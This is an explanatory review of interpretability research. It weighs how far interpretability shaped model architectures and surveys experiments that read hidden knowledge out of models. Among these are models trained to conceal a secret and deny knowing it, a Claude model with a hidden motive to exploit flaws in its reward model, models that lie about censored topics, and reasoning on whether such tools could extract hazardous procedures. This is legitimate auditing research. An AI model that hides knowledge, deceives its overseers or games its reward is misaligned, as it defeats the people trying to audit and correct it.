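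Vollmer also reports no Metis model trained without the memory from the start, so the drawbacks of including it remain unknown. Zheng and colleagues found gains in smaller models, so the result does show that a model large enough to benefit from a lookup memory can still learn not to use it. Vollmer plans a table of 50 billion parameters for the next Metis model. The larger table should greatly reduce the sharing of rows, but only a run with Engram's own gate would show whether Metis's gate was at fault.

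## How much credit interpretability deserves for better models

Estimates of how much interpretability has improved models depend on indirect evidence, such as citations, surveys and the reasons developers give for their designs. Researchers can measure what a component adds to a model by training the model with and without it, but they can't do the same for the research that suggested the component, because nobody can rerun the history of machine learning without, for example, the discovery of induction heads.

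### What researchers cite and report

The main quantitative study is *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024). It built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting with every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on natural language processing, then adding the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them. A classifier assigned topics to the added papers from their titles and abstracts. It was fairly rough, separating interpretability papers from others with 78% and 88% accuracy on two sets of papers with known topics.

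Their category, interpretability and analysis, covers any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, so it includes studies that only score a model's outputs. For example, many of the new methods they trace to this research reduce bias, and the papers presenting those methods cite datasets for measuring stereotypes.

Other researchers clearly read interpretability papers. Mosbach and colleagues found that a random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from the same year, and that most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics. They also measured how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others, and only papers on large language models scored higher.

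Two members of the team sorted 556 papers into themes to find out what the influence consisted of. Of these, 456 came from outside the field and drew heavily on one of its ten most cited papers, according to labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods. Bias and reasoning were more common themes than pretraining and architecture. The other 100 papers were the 50 most cited inside the field and the 50 most cited outside it. Only 22 of the 50 outside papers drew heavily on any interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the most influential work in language processing acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

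Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of those outsiders, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower, but still possible, without it. Its influence looked weakest in engineering large language models, where 31% rated it unimportant, the highest share for any of five areas. Respondents who worked on interpretability credited it with less of the field's progress than outsiders did. The researchers suggest that insiders may be judging the average paper, while outsiders mostly know the famous ones.

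None of this measures causal contribution, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research. Suppose a team finds a useful gate by trying 30 variants, notices that attention sinks have disappeared, and cites the research on sinks to explain why. The citation graph then records an influence on a design that already existed. Real influence can also go uncited. An engineer who pictures the residual stream as a shared channel may never cite the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues that described it that way.

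Survey answers have a similar weakness, because respondents have to imagine a history that did not happen. The sample was also unrepresentative of the people who choose architectures for large models. Of the respondents, 41% were PhD students, and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The initial set of papers left out those from the main machine learning conferences and from Anthropic's website, where the work on induction heads appeared. These gaps could make the field's influence on architecture look smaller than it was.

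Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) return to the subject in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, but theirs is a position paper, and Mosbach is a co-author. They call interpretability work actionable only if it informs decisions that people would not otherwise have made, which is a stricter standard than citation.

Orgad and colleagues find some work that meets this standard, including methods for editing a model's stored facts and a more efficient way to fine-tune models, but they describe such successes as a relatively small part of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues write that architectural improvements still come largely from trial and error, and present interpretability as a way to narrow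 the choices in future.

### Reasons that developers give

Since 2025, developers have used attention gates, short convolutions and hybrids of attention with linear layers in large models. The reports released with these models are a different kind of evidence, because developers sometimes explain in them why they chose these designs.

The gate that Qiu and colleagues found by comparing variants went into Qwen3-Next in 2025. Alibaba has combined gated attention with Gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post by LMSYS, a group that builds software for running language models. The American company Arcee AI also used the gate in Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens.

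In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) list the effects of gating that Qiu and colleagues had found: fewer attention sinks, smaller activations, better test scores and better handling of long texts. They add that gating also seems to stabilise training, and call this a key motivation for using it. The project had limited time and computing power, so a failed run would have been a serious setback. Trinity Large finished training without any sudden jumps in its loss, but gating can't be given all the credit, because Sirovatka and colleagues also normalised the queries and keys for stability and changed how the model balances work among its experts after early runs became unstable.

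Interpretability played a modest part in this history, because Arcee took its gate from Qiu and colleagues rather than from the earlier, explanation-based design of Bondarenko and colleagues. But research on sinks did give Arcee one of its reasons for using the gate, since developers would have little reason to see fewer sinks as an advantage if nobody had shown that sinks cause trouble.

The connection is harder to trace for short convolutions. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters. It applies short convolutions to the keys and values, and again to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Thinking Machines says it chose each departure from the usual design for efficiency and performance on long texts. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) gives an explanation closer to the research on local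 mixing, which is that the convolution handles local information and so frees the attention and expert layers for other work. But Hugging Face, which distributes the model, did not design it, so its explanation may not reflect the designers' reasons.

Allen-Zhu points out that Inkling and another open model, Marin 535B, adopted short convolutions after the Canon results became public. The timing doesn't show that they borrowed the idea, because such convolutions were already standard in linear models. Both models also apply them to the keys, which is a more general form of the key blending that Olsson and colleagues used in 2022 to test their theory of induction heads. This similarity could also have arisen without any influence.

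Developers of hybrids usually cite efficiency. Qwen3-Next alternates linear layers with full attention. According to vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running models, the linear layers process long texts efficiently and full attention allows high-fidelity reasoning. Allen-Zhu proposes instead that linear layers supply knowledge and handle very short passages, while attention retrieves facts from further back in the text. This fits the recall failures of purely linear models, but Allen-Zhu says that the experiments only motivate the idea and do not test it. If the idea is right, researchers have used interpretability and behavioural tests to explain why hybrids work, but only after developers had adopted them for another reason. The explanation could still help developers decide how much attention to keep.

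*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen team's own account, emphasises testing and describes the experiments used to select each part of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. One new part, the gated residual, rescales activations and makes training more stable, which allowed the team to use a higher learning rate and larger batches. Members of the team had earlier argued that outliers serve to rescale activations. That analysis may have suggested where to look for improvements, but the team kept the gated residual because it performed well.

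The reasons developers give for using a component are weak evidence about where the idea came from. Reports written after training explain why a component stayed in the model, and one that was kept because "it made training stable" may still have been discovered by studying activations. These reports do show that developers adopt components for measured gains in cost, stability and handling of long texts. An interpretability finding can suggest a design, but the design then has to pass the same tests as any other.

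### The argument over H3

H3 is one of the clearest acknowledged cases of interpretability influencing a model's design, since Fu and colleagues chose its two recall tests because of the research on induction heads. In 2023, some AI safety researchers presented it as a real example of interpretability making AI more capable, a worry that had been mostly theoretical until then. Critics replied that researchers had studied how networks perform toy tasks long before anyone analysed circuits. They also doubted that H3 mattered much, because few designs that build extra structure into a network keep their advantage at larger scales.

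Mamba, which appeared at the end of that year, weakened the second reply. It matched the training efficiency of good transformers in its developers' tests and generated text with much less computation. One critic then conceded that this line of work was the strongest case for interpretability having advanced capabilities, but still gave interpretability little of the credit, noting that Mamba's designers had not even used the particular tests from the induction-head paper. Later models further weakened the idea that such designs would stay small. Allen-Zhu notes that Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet now underpin some of the largest open hybrid models. Both also contain the short convolution that H3 introduced to this family.

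People can agree on this history and still disagree about credit, because there is more than one way to divide it. Suppose a design with a value of 1 could have come from either of two sources: the discovery of induction heads, or the older practice of testing recall. Without induction heads the design would still have appeared, so their counterfactual contribution is

1 − 1 = 0

By the same reasoning, the older practice also contributed nothing, although the two sources together account for the whole design. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this result by averaging what each source adds over every order in which the sources could arrive. Induction heads add 1 if they come first and 0 if they come second, so their share is

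(1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2

If the design had needed both sources, each would have a counterfactual contribution of 1 but still a Shapley value of 1/2. If either source would have been enough, one person can say that induction heads made no difference and another can credit them with half of H3, even if they agree on every fact. If testing alone would have led to H3 but two years later, the discovery of induction heads let people use H3 two years earlier.

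The strongest claim against giving interpretability credit is that nobody has yet used it to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. Others objected that Chris Olah, who pioneered the study of circuits, had changed the way many people think about neural networks, much as a good linear algebra textbook improves research that never cites it. Skeptics replied that such influence is very hard to attribute, and that the most useful intuitions seem to come from elsewhere. The objection is plausible but hard to confirm or refute, because it doesn't name a particular improvement.

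### Potts's list of successes

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists several model improvements that he credits to interpretability. In the earliest, from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method for interpreting image classifiers to find one that set a record on ImageNet. Potts also says that the discovery of induction heads led to the H3 and Based architectures, that research on causal structure led to better ways to steer language models, and that the discovery of register tokens led to better vision transformers.

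These examples vary in strength. Registers are a good case of an explanation that came before the design, although the gains were uneven. Behavioural tests contributed at least as much to H3 and Based as any study of a network's internals did. Steering changes how people control a finished model and doesn't improve its architecture.

Potts argues more broadly that every major innovation comes from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. Much of that analysis is informal and mixed with intuition and experiment, but Potts still counts it as interpretability. On this definition, the Qwen team's comparison of gates probably qualifies, and so would almost any careful engineering. That makes the claim that interpretability improves models nearly impossible to deny, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether studying circuits or activations is worth the money. Potts seems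 to recognise that sceptics will want more, and advises the field to produce more concrete improvements to models.

The narrower definition has its own problem, because it would exclude *Zoology*, which explained a failure more precisely than many studies of activations do. For deciding what to fund, it may be more useful to ask what each method found that a cheaper one would have missed. Interventions on trained networks have made such findings in only a few cases so far, such as that of Mamba's short convolution.

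### The Bitter Lesson

Another objection is that improvements from interpretability may not last. The AI researcher Rich Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that simple systems, given enough computing power, always overtake customised systems that rely on human knowledge. If interpretability mainly leads people to build their own understanding into networks, its improvements should disappear as computing power grows.

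Some results fit this prediction. Attention gates helped dense models less in the Qwen team's longest runs, and the saving from adding Canon layers to gated linear attention shrank as models grew.

Other results don't. Allen-Zhu found that a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and Canon layers scored 58.9 on the 13-test average after 1 trillion tokens, while an ordinary one scored 57.7 after 2 trillion. The two runs used different batch sizes and ranges of learning rates, so Allen-Zhu treats the comparison as illustrative. Still, in this comparison, adding Canon layers, which increase the parameter count by 0.15%, helped more than doubling the data. Their benefit to transformers also showed no sign of shrinking up to 8 billion parameters, though the largest models are far bigger.

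Potts disagrees that designs based on interpretability must be highly customised, and gives positional encoding as a counterexample. Early transformers learned or computed a fixed vector for each absolute position. Researchers studied the limits of this scheme and what models had learned from it, then developed encodings that let models handle very long texts. Potts argues that scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough, and that the new encodings contain no human knowledge about language.

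The answer is persuasive about what such a design can look like, but less so about how much credit interpretability deserves. Potts calls the research interpretability only in a broad sense, and current developers choose their encodings by results. Thinking Machines used a relative encoding in Inkling instead of the widely used rotary one because the relative encoding performed better, including on texts longer than those in training. Trinity Large uses rotary encoding in three of every four layers and no positional encoding in the fourth.

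The components that have spread furthest are also simple. A gate lets an attention head contribute nothing, and a short convolution lets a token use information from its neighbours, whatever the text is about. The Bitter Lesson is a stronger argument against designs that fix what a network computes, such as a number format built for decimal arithmetic, than against general components like these. People also built attention and residual connections into networks, and both survived scaling.

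### Search without explanation

If developers choose components by results, they could try many designs without explaining why they work. Automated architecture search uses a program to do this. In 2021, one such search by Google researchers found a component very similar to those that interpretability researchers now study. The program repeatedly altered a transformer's code and kept the versions that trained best. The result, Primer, applies a short convolution to the queries, keys and values, as Allen-Zhu notes. Elhage and colleagues described the induction head in the same year, so the search did not depend on their explanation.

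Primer is good evidence that local mixing would have been discovered without interpretability. It is weaker evidence that search can replace understanding, because finding a component does not show why it works or where else it would help. Canon layers also go in three places besides the one Primer found, but Allen-Zhu found those by experiment too.

Computing time is the main limit on search, whether people or programs run it. The 64 models in Allen-Zhu's large comparison took about 1.2 million GPU-hours, and developing the designs and the rules for comparing them took about another million. Allen-Zhu estimates that the computing time for the 64 runs could instead train between 10,000 and 100,000 small models on synthetic tasks.

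Tests that use little compute are also easy to misread. Allen-Zhu cites research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. New optimizers were claimed to save 29 to 50% of training compared with the standard AdamW, but when other researchers tuned AdamW properly, the saving was at most 9% for one class of optimizers at 1.2 billion parameters. An automated search that compares its candidates with a poorly tuned baseline would accept many improvements that shrink once the baseline is tuned properly.

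A search also keeps only the designs that score well on its tests. For example, a search guided by Allen-Zhu's 13-test average would have chosen linear models and missed their weakness at retrieval. Research into recall gave designers a reason to test for it. This may be a larger contribution than any single component, although it would hardly show up in citation counts.

The Qwen team describes the same difficulty. In some of its experiments, designs looked equal during pretraining and differed only in later evaluation. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* identifies evaluation speed as the tightest bottleneck and calls for a test that uses fewer resources, run on medium-sized models, that reliably predicts how designs will rank after post-training. Allen-Zhu's synthetic tasks might serve as this test, but Allen-Zhu checked their predictions only on models without post-training,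 so it isn't known whether they can predict rankings after it.

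## Experiments on reading out knowledge a model does not state

The tools that help engineers understand a network might also let someone extract knowledge that it does not state. Researchers can measure how much these tools recover only if they already know the right answers, so they have mostly tested harmless facts, such as which company makes a bus or which word a model has been trained not to reveal. These tests show that models do contain more than they state. But working with a model's outputs often recovers as much as reading its activations, and some of the knowledge that seems to come from the model under study comes from the tool instead.

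### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A single answer is a poor test of what a model knows, because the model may answer correctly under one wording and wrongly under another. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead collect many plausible answers to a question, give each one a score S, and count how often the right answers outrank the wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

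The same formula works for different kinds of score. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to text, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores can use activations. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones as their internal score. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

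One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows the scores Google's Gemma 2 9B gave to two correct and two wrong answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
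| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the two wrong ones gives four pairs. The probability of generating an answer ranks only one pair correctly, "Volvo" above "BMW Group", so K = 1/4. The probability of calling an answer true also ranks only one pair correctly, "Volvo Buses" above "BMW". Its tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as a failure, so K = 1/4. The probe ranks all four pairs correctly, so K = 1.

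K measures only the order of the answers. The probe scored "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group", and gave even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being correct. K also depends on which wrong answers are in the set. Gekhman and colleagues included two more wrong answers, "Stellantis" and "BMW engines", which raised the two external scores to 3/8 and 5/8.

The researchers asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and every type of question. Its K was 40% higher on average (0.7 rather than 0.5, for example). This doesn't mean the models held 40% more facts.

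The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model whether an answer was true was always the best external method, and it worked especially well on Llama. A model can therefore confirm some answers that it fails to produce, and asking it to do so requires no access to its internals.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it. The share falls to 7.2% if we count only the questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

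In these cases, the probe could identify the correct answer only after the researchers had put it on the list. The models' default answers were correct 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on someone being able to supply the correct answer. A list of companies would be enough to find the maker of a bus, but nobody could list the candidates for an answer several paragraphs long.

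The probe also needed about 2,000 training questions with known answers, most of which the model already answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues did not test models larger than 9 billion parameters, because sampling and marking so many answers takes a lot of computation.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied deliberate concealment, which the bus example did not involve. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they have it. One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another follows an encoded instruction but will not reveal it. The third answers as if it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it when asked. The training examples never state the word or the user's gender, so the model has to infer them.

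A smaller language model then acted as an auditor. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool, and guessed the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, which makes the task much easier than a real investigation. When the secret was the user's gender, for example, the auditor had only two options.

In ordinary conversations, where the replies contained clues, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original models, before they had learned any secret. These readings didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, so the useful signal came from training the models to keep secrets. The one exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

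When the model was asked directly for the secret, methods that used only its input and output text did best, succeeding more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Methods that read the model's internals also helped in those settings, but less. In the secret-word setting, nearly every method failed at first, although combining several improved the results.

The internal methods were weaker because a model can refuse a direct request without using the secret. Its weights still contain the secret, but a tool that reads activations can recover it only when the current text activates it, which happened in just a fraction of the replies. In a conversation full of hints, by contrast, the model has to use the secret word to produce the next hint.

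In an earlier draft of the study, the internal methods looked much better. The models for the secret word and the user's gender had been trained only on a few hundred examples related to their secrets, which biased their activations towards the secret. When Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, most of that advantage disappeared. Any experiment with a planted secret carries this risk, because short, narrow training can leave a much clearer trace than knowledge learned during pretraining. The researchers also note that a person or a capable model might uncover these secrets just by talking to the model for longer.

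In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, comparing a secret-keeping model with its original exposed most secret words. The comparison worked better still after additional training on differences between models, even for models that were not part of that training.

### How natural language autoencoders learn to describe activations

The auditor needed to know what kind of secret to look for, but a natural language autoencoder does not. In this version of the activation verbaliser, from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, both the verbaliser and the reconstructor start as copies of the target, the model under study. The reconstructor sees only the description of an activation h and produces an estimate ĥ. Training lowers the average squared distance between h and ĥ, which the researchers report as

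variance explained = 1 − (error of ĥ) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor gives 0.3, the verbaliser and reconstructor together explain 0.7 of the variance. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so both copies first train on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that produced each activation. This raises the share of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and rewarding accurate reconstructions then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

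Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested accuracy in five settings where they knew what the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they examined, though sometimes only a little. The verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test. They note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores are useful for comparing verbalisers but don't show that a verbaliser is necessary.

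They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code, in which case the ordinary meaning of a description would not matter. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

To measure how much the descriptions made up, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke each one into separate claims and checked them against the text. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim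 was true. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to test than these claims about the text, because there is no text to check them against.

An experiment that changed the model's activations provides some evidence about reasoning. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match the new description. So, at least in this example, the original description contained information the model was using.

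A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a secret motive. It had learned to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers, which led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditing agent with a verbaliser discovered the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The result depended on which layer the verbaliser read. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

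### Identifying an activation without describing it

Good reconstruction is weaker evidence that a description is true than it appears. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a library's catalogue number picks out one book without describing its contents.

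Chalnev built an early system of the same type. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its descriptions were good enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but linear probes classified the same activations better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately instead of treating a good reconstruction as proof that the whole description is true.

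In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained verbalisers for Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds in the usual way, then added 50 rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The verbalisers' checkable claims became much more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. But when the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, because a verbaliser can avoid false claims by making few definite ones.

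Continuing the ordinary training did not reliably help either. Every test score rose in the first 100 rounds, but some then fell while reconstruction kept improving. For example, later descriptions were less informative about when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such details contribute little to reconstruction, so training replaces them with details that contribute more.

Their study also has some of the best evidence that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal what the model cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. The model received either the text itself or descriptions of its own activations from reading that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text under almost all of 32 wordings of the question.

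Claude Opus 4.8, though, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when given only the text. The information was hard for a small model to report, but a person who wanted it could have given the text to a better model. The verbaliser's training also began with descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the comparison does not rule out that these taught it to draw inferences that Qwen3-8B does not.

### Whose knowledge a description contains

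Li and colleagues' control addresses this problem. A Llama model given only the original text did as well as a trained verbaliser. In a second experiment, they trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions from the recovered text. The Llama model matched or beat the verbaliser on four of the six kinds of fact. On such questions, a verbaliser may do little more than recover the prompt and answer from general knowledge.

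To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbaliser's, the researchers invented people with made-up attributes, such as a favourite food or board game, and taught these facts only to the target. Neither of the two verbalisation methods they tested got any attribute right. In another version, the researchers shuffled real attributes so that a person's name no longer suggested the right country or food. The verbalisers then gave the stereotypical answer more often than the one the target had learned.

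Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, teaching the invented facts to the verbaliser instead of the target. A verbaliser that reported only what was in the target should have scored zero. The verbalisers scored between 12 and 50%, depending on the attribute and the method. They had learned only a handful of possible values for each attribute, so lucky guesses may account for some of this, but not for scores near 50%.

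These experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and methods older than the natural language autoencoder. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, the autoencoder sometimes named a fictional research paper that the target had learned about, even though the paper was not in the autoencoder's training text. But its verbaliser had started as a copy of the target, so it already had the target's knowledge. The result is consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion that a verbaliser may need to share the knowledge it describes.

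This is a serious confound for an auditor who wants to know what a model is computing. It matters less to someone who only wants a fact, since a true answer is useful wherever it came from, and a verbaliser that is a copy of the target holds the same facts. But if the verbaliser comes from another model and supplies the fact itself, that person could have asked the other model directly.

Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raise the same difficulty. A user can ask an oracle about a particular topic instead of waiting for a description to mention it. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports mostly disappointing results. When a model was about to choose between two answers, the oracle scored 0.55 at predicting the choice, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On arithmetic problems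 it made up numbers. It did somewhat better at identifying the tokens just before and after a given point in a model's reasoning, and it beat a language model that saw the same tokens.

The most relevant test involved Chinese models that lie about censored political topics. The oracle was built from Qwen, one of these model families, so it already knew the facts the models were hiding. According to the same post, the oracle answered more readily when it received no activations, which suggests that training it as an oracle had weakened its refusals. A disclosure caused by this retraining would look as if the oracle had read the information from another model's activations.

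### An oracle that learned not to report a word

Read-out tools can also fail to report information that is present. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five words without writing it. They expected an oracle trained on the activations of a model with a given secret word to become especially good at reading that word.

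Oracles were worse at naming a secret word if they had learned from a model that was hiding a word itself, especially the same word. With models trained only on the hinting game, an oracle that had learned from the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles that had learned from a model hiding a different word and 35% for those that had learned from a model hiding the same word. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" and "moon" oracles each had trouble with the word hidden by the model they had learned from. With models trained to refuse firmly, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

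Probes could still detect the word in the oracle's own activations, so the failure arose between those activations and the output. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the oracle's training in a band of middle layers, the correct word became more likely again. Perhaps an oracle trained on examples that all contain the same concept learns to treat it as background, though the experiments do not establish this.

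These results cover only one base model and five words, so we can't say how common such blind spots are. They do show that an oracle's failure to report some knowledge is weak evidence that the model lacks it, which is a problem for anyone using an oracle to check whether unlearning has worked.

### From a planted word to a usable procedure

Some of these findings probably apply to hazardous knowledge too. Models are likely to contain facts that they can recognise but rarely produce, whatever the subject. The secret-keeping experiments also suggest that when a model has been trained to withhold something, other methods often extract it more effectively than reading the model's internals. A developer who protects only against white-box tools would therefore often leave more effective methods unblocked.

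These success rates do not carry over to extracting a working procedure, because the secrets in the experiments were much smaller. A user's gender is one bit of information, and one word out of 50,000 is less than 16 bits. A procedure has many steps, which must all be correct and in the right order. If a tool got each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a whole ten-step procedure right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 70% per step, it would do so less than 3% of the time. Natural language autoencoders are also least reliable on specific details, where mistakes are most likely to make a procedure fail. True and invented steps would appear in the same confident prose, and there would be no known answer to check them against.

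A single activation is also unlikely to contain a long procedure. The model would have to work through the steps, and a tool would have to read activations at many positions and put the results in order. The tool is unnecessary if the model writes out the steps, but if the model refuses, it may never retrieve the knowledge, as happened with the secret word.

Even tests on harmless reasoning have required verbalisers to recover much less than a full procedure. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether verbalisers could reveal how Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems when it did not write out its working. A verbaliser passed if any one of five descriptions mentioned a plausible technique, even if it gave no steps or intermediate results.

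The harmless tests are a better guide to a narrower case, where an expert has most of a procedure but lacks one short fact. The expert might be able to list the possible answers, as one can list bus manufacturers, and test the few that a probe ranks highest. Gekhman and colleagues tested their probe only on the kinds of question it was trained on, such as those about spouses and record labels, so it is unknown whether it would rank technical answers correctly.

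## Reading knowledge out of chess and biology models

Some of what a model has learned may be new to everyone, unlike the bus makers and secret words. Barez and colleagues point out that a network trained on a complex game such as chess may find solutions its developers did not anticipate, and that interpretability could recover them. This would also change the risk, because an extracted fact could be new even to an expert.

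### Microscope AI

The main proposal for learning from models in this way is microscope AI, which Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Developers would examine what a trained model learned and act on the findings themselves, without deploying the model or using its answers. Hubinger contrasts Google Translate, which is useful for its translations, with an interface that would give people the knowledge of language implicit in Google Translate's network.

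This approach appeals on safety grounds because a model that people only inspect takes no actions in the world. But Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI agents, and he put more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing. He also expected models to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, then harder once they passed it, as their concepts, though still crisp, became increasingly alien to people.

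Chess gives this idea some support. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, although it had taught itself without seeing any human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or may hold familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

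Microscope AI did poorly in an early test, the game of Go. In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan noted that Go programs had changed how people judge opening moves in the corners, but that people had learned this by watching the programs play and reading their estimates of who was winning. He knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from examining the networks' internals. As far as he knew, nobody had established whether the networks understood the late endgame, the one part of Go with a satisfactory mathematical theory to check them against.

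### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to read knowledge out of a chess network, which nobody had managed for Go. AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses these to explore a tree of continuations and pick the best line of play. The researchers reasoned that when AlphaZero prefers one line to another, some concept in the network's activations should often explain the choice.

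They represented a concept as a vector v in the activations of one layer. To find one, they took AlphaZero's chosen line and a worse line from the same search tree. With z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) for the activations after t moves of each line, they looked for a vector that satisfied

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t

and had the smallest possible sum of absolute entries. A vector of zeros passes trivially and has to be ruled out. Keeping the sum small pushes most entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

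Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one move they are (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one, and after two moves they are (1, 6, 2) and (3, 4, 0). The vector (0, 1, 0) gives the chosen line the higher score both times, 5 against 3 and then 6 against 4. Neither of the other activations is higher in the chosen line both times. The second activation might represent something that AlphaZero chooses moves to increase, such as the activity of its pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things that it chooses moves to avoid. Schut and colleagues also compared the chosen line with worse lines that branched off later, so fewer vectors fit by chance.

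Unlike a probe, this method needs no labelled examples, because AlphaZero's own preferences provide the contrast. It can therefore find concepts that no one has named. It can also produce many useless vectors, including some that fit only one position, so most of the work went into filtering them.

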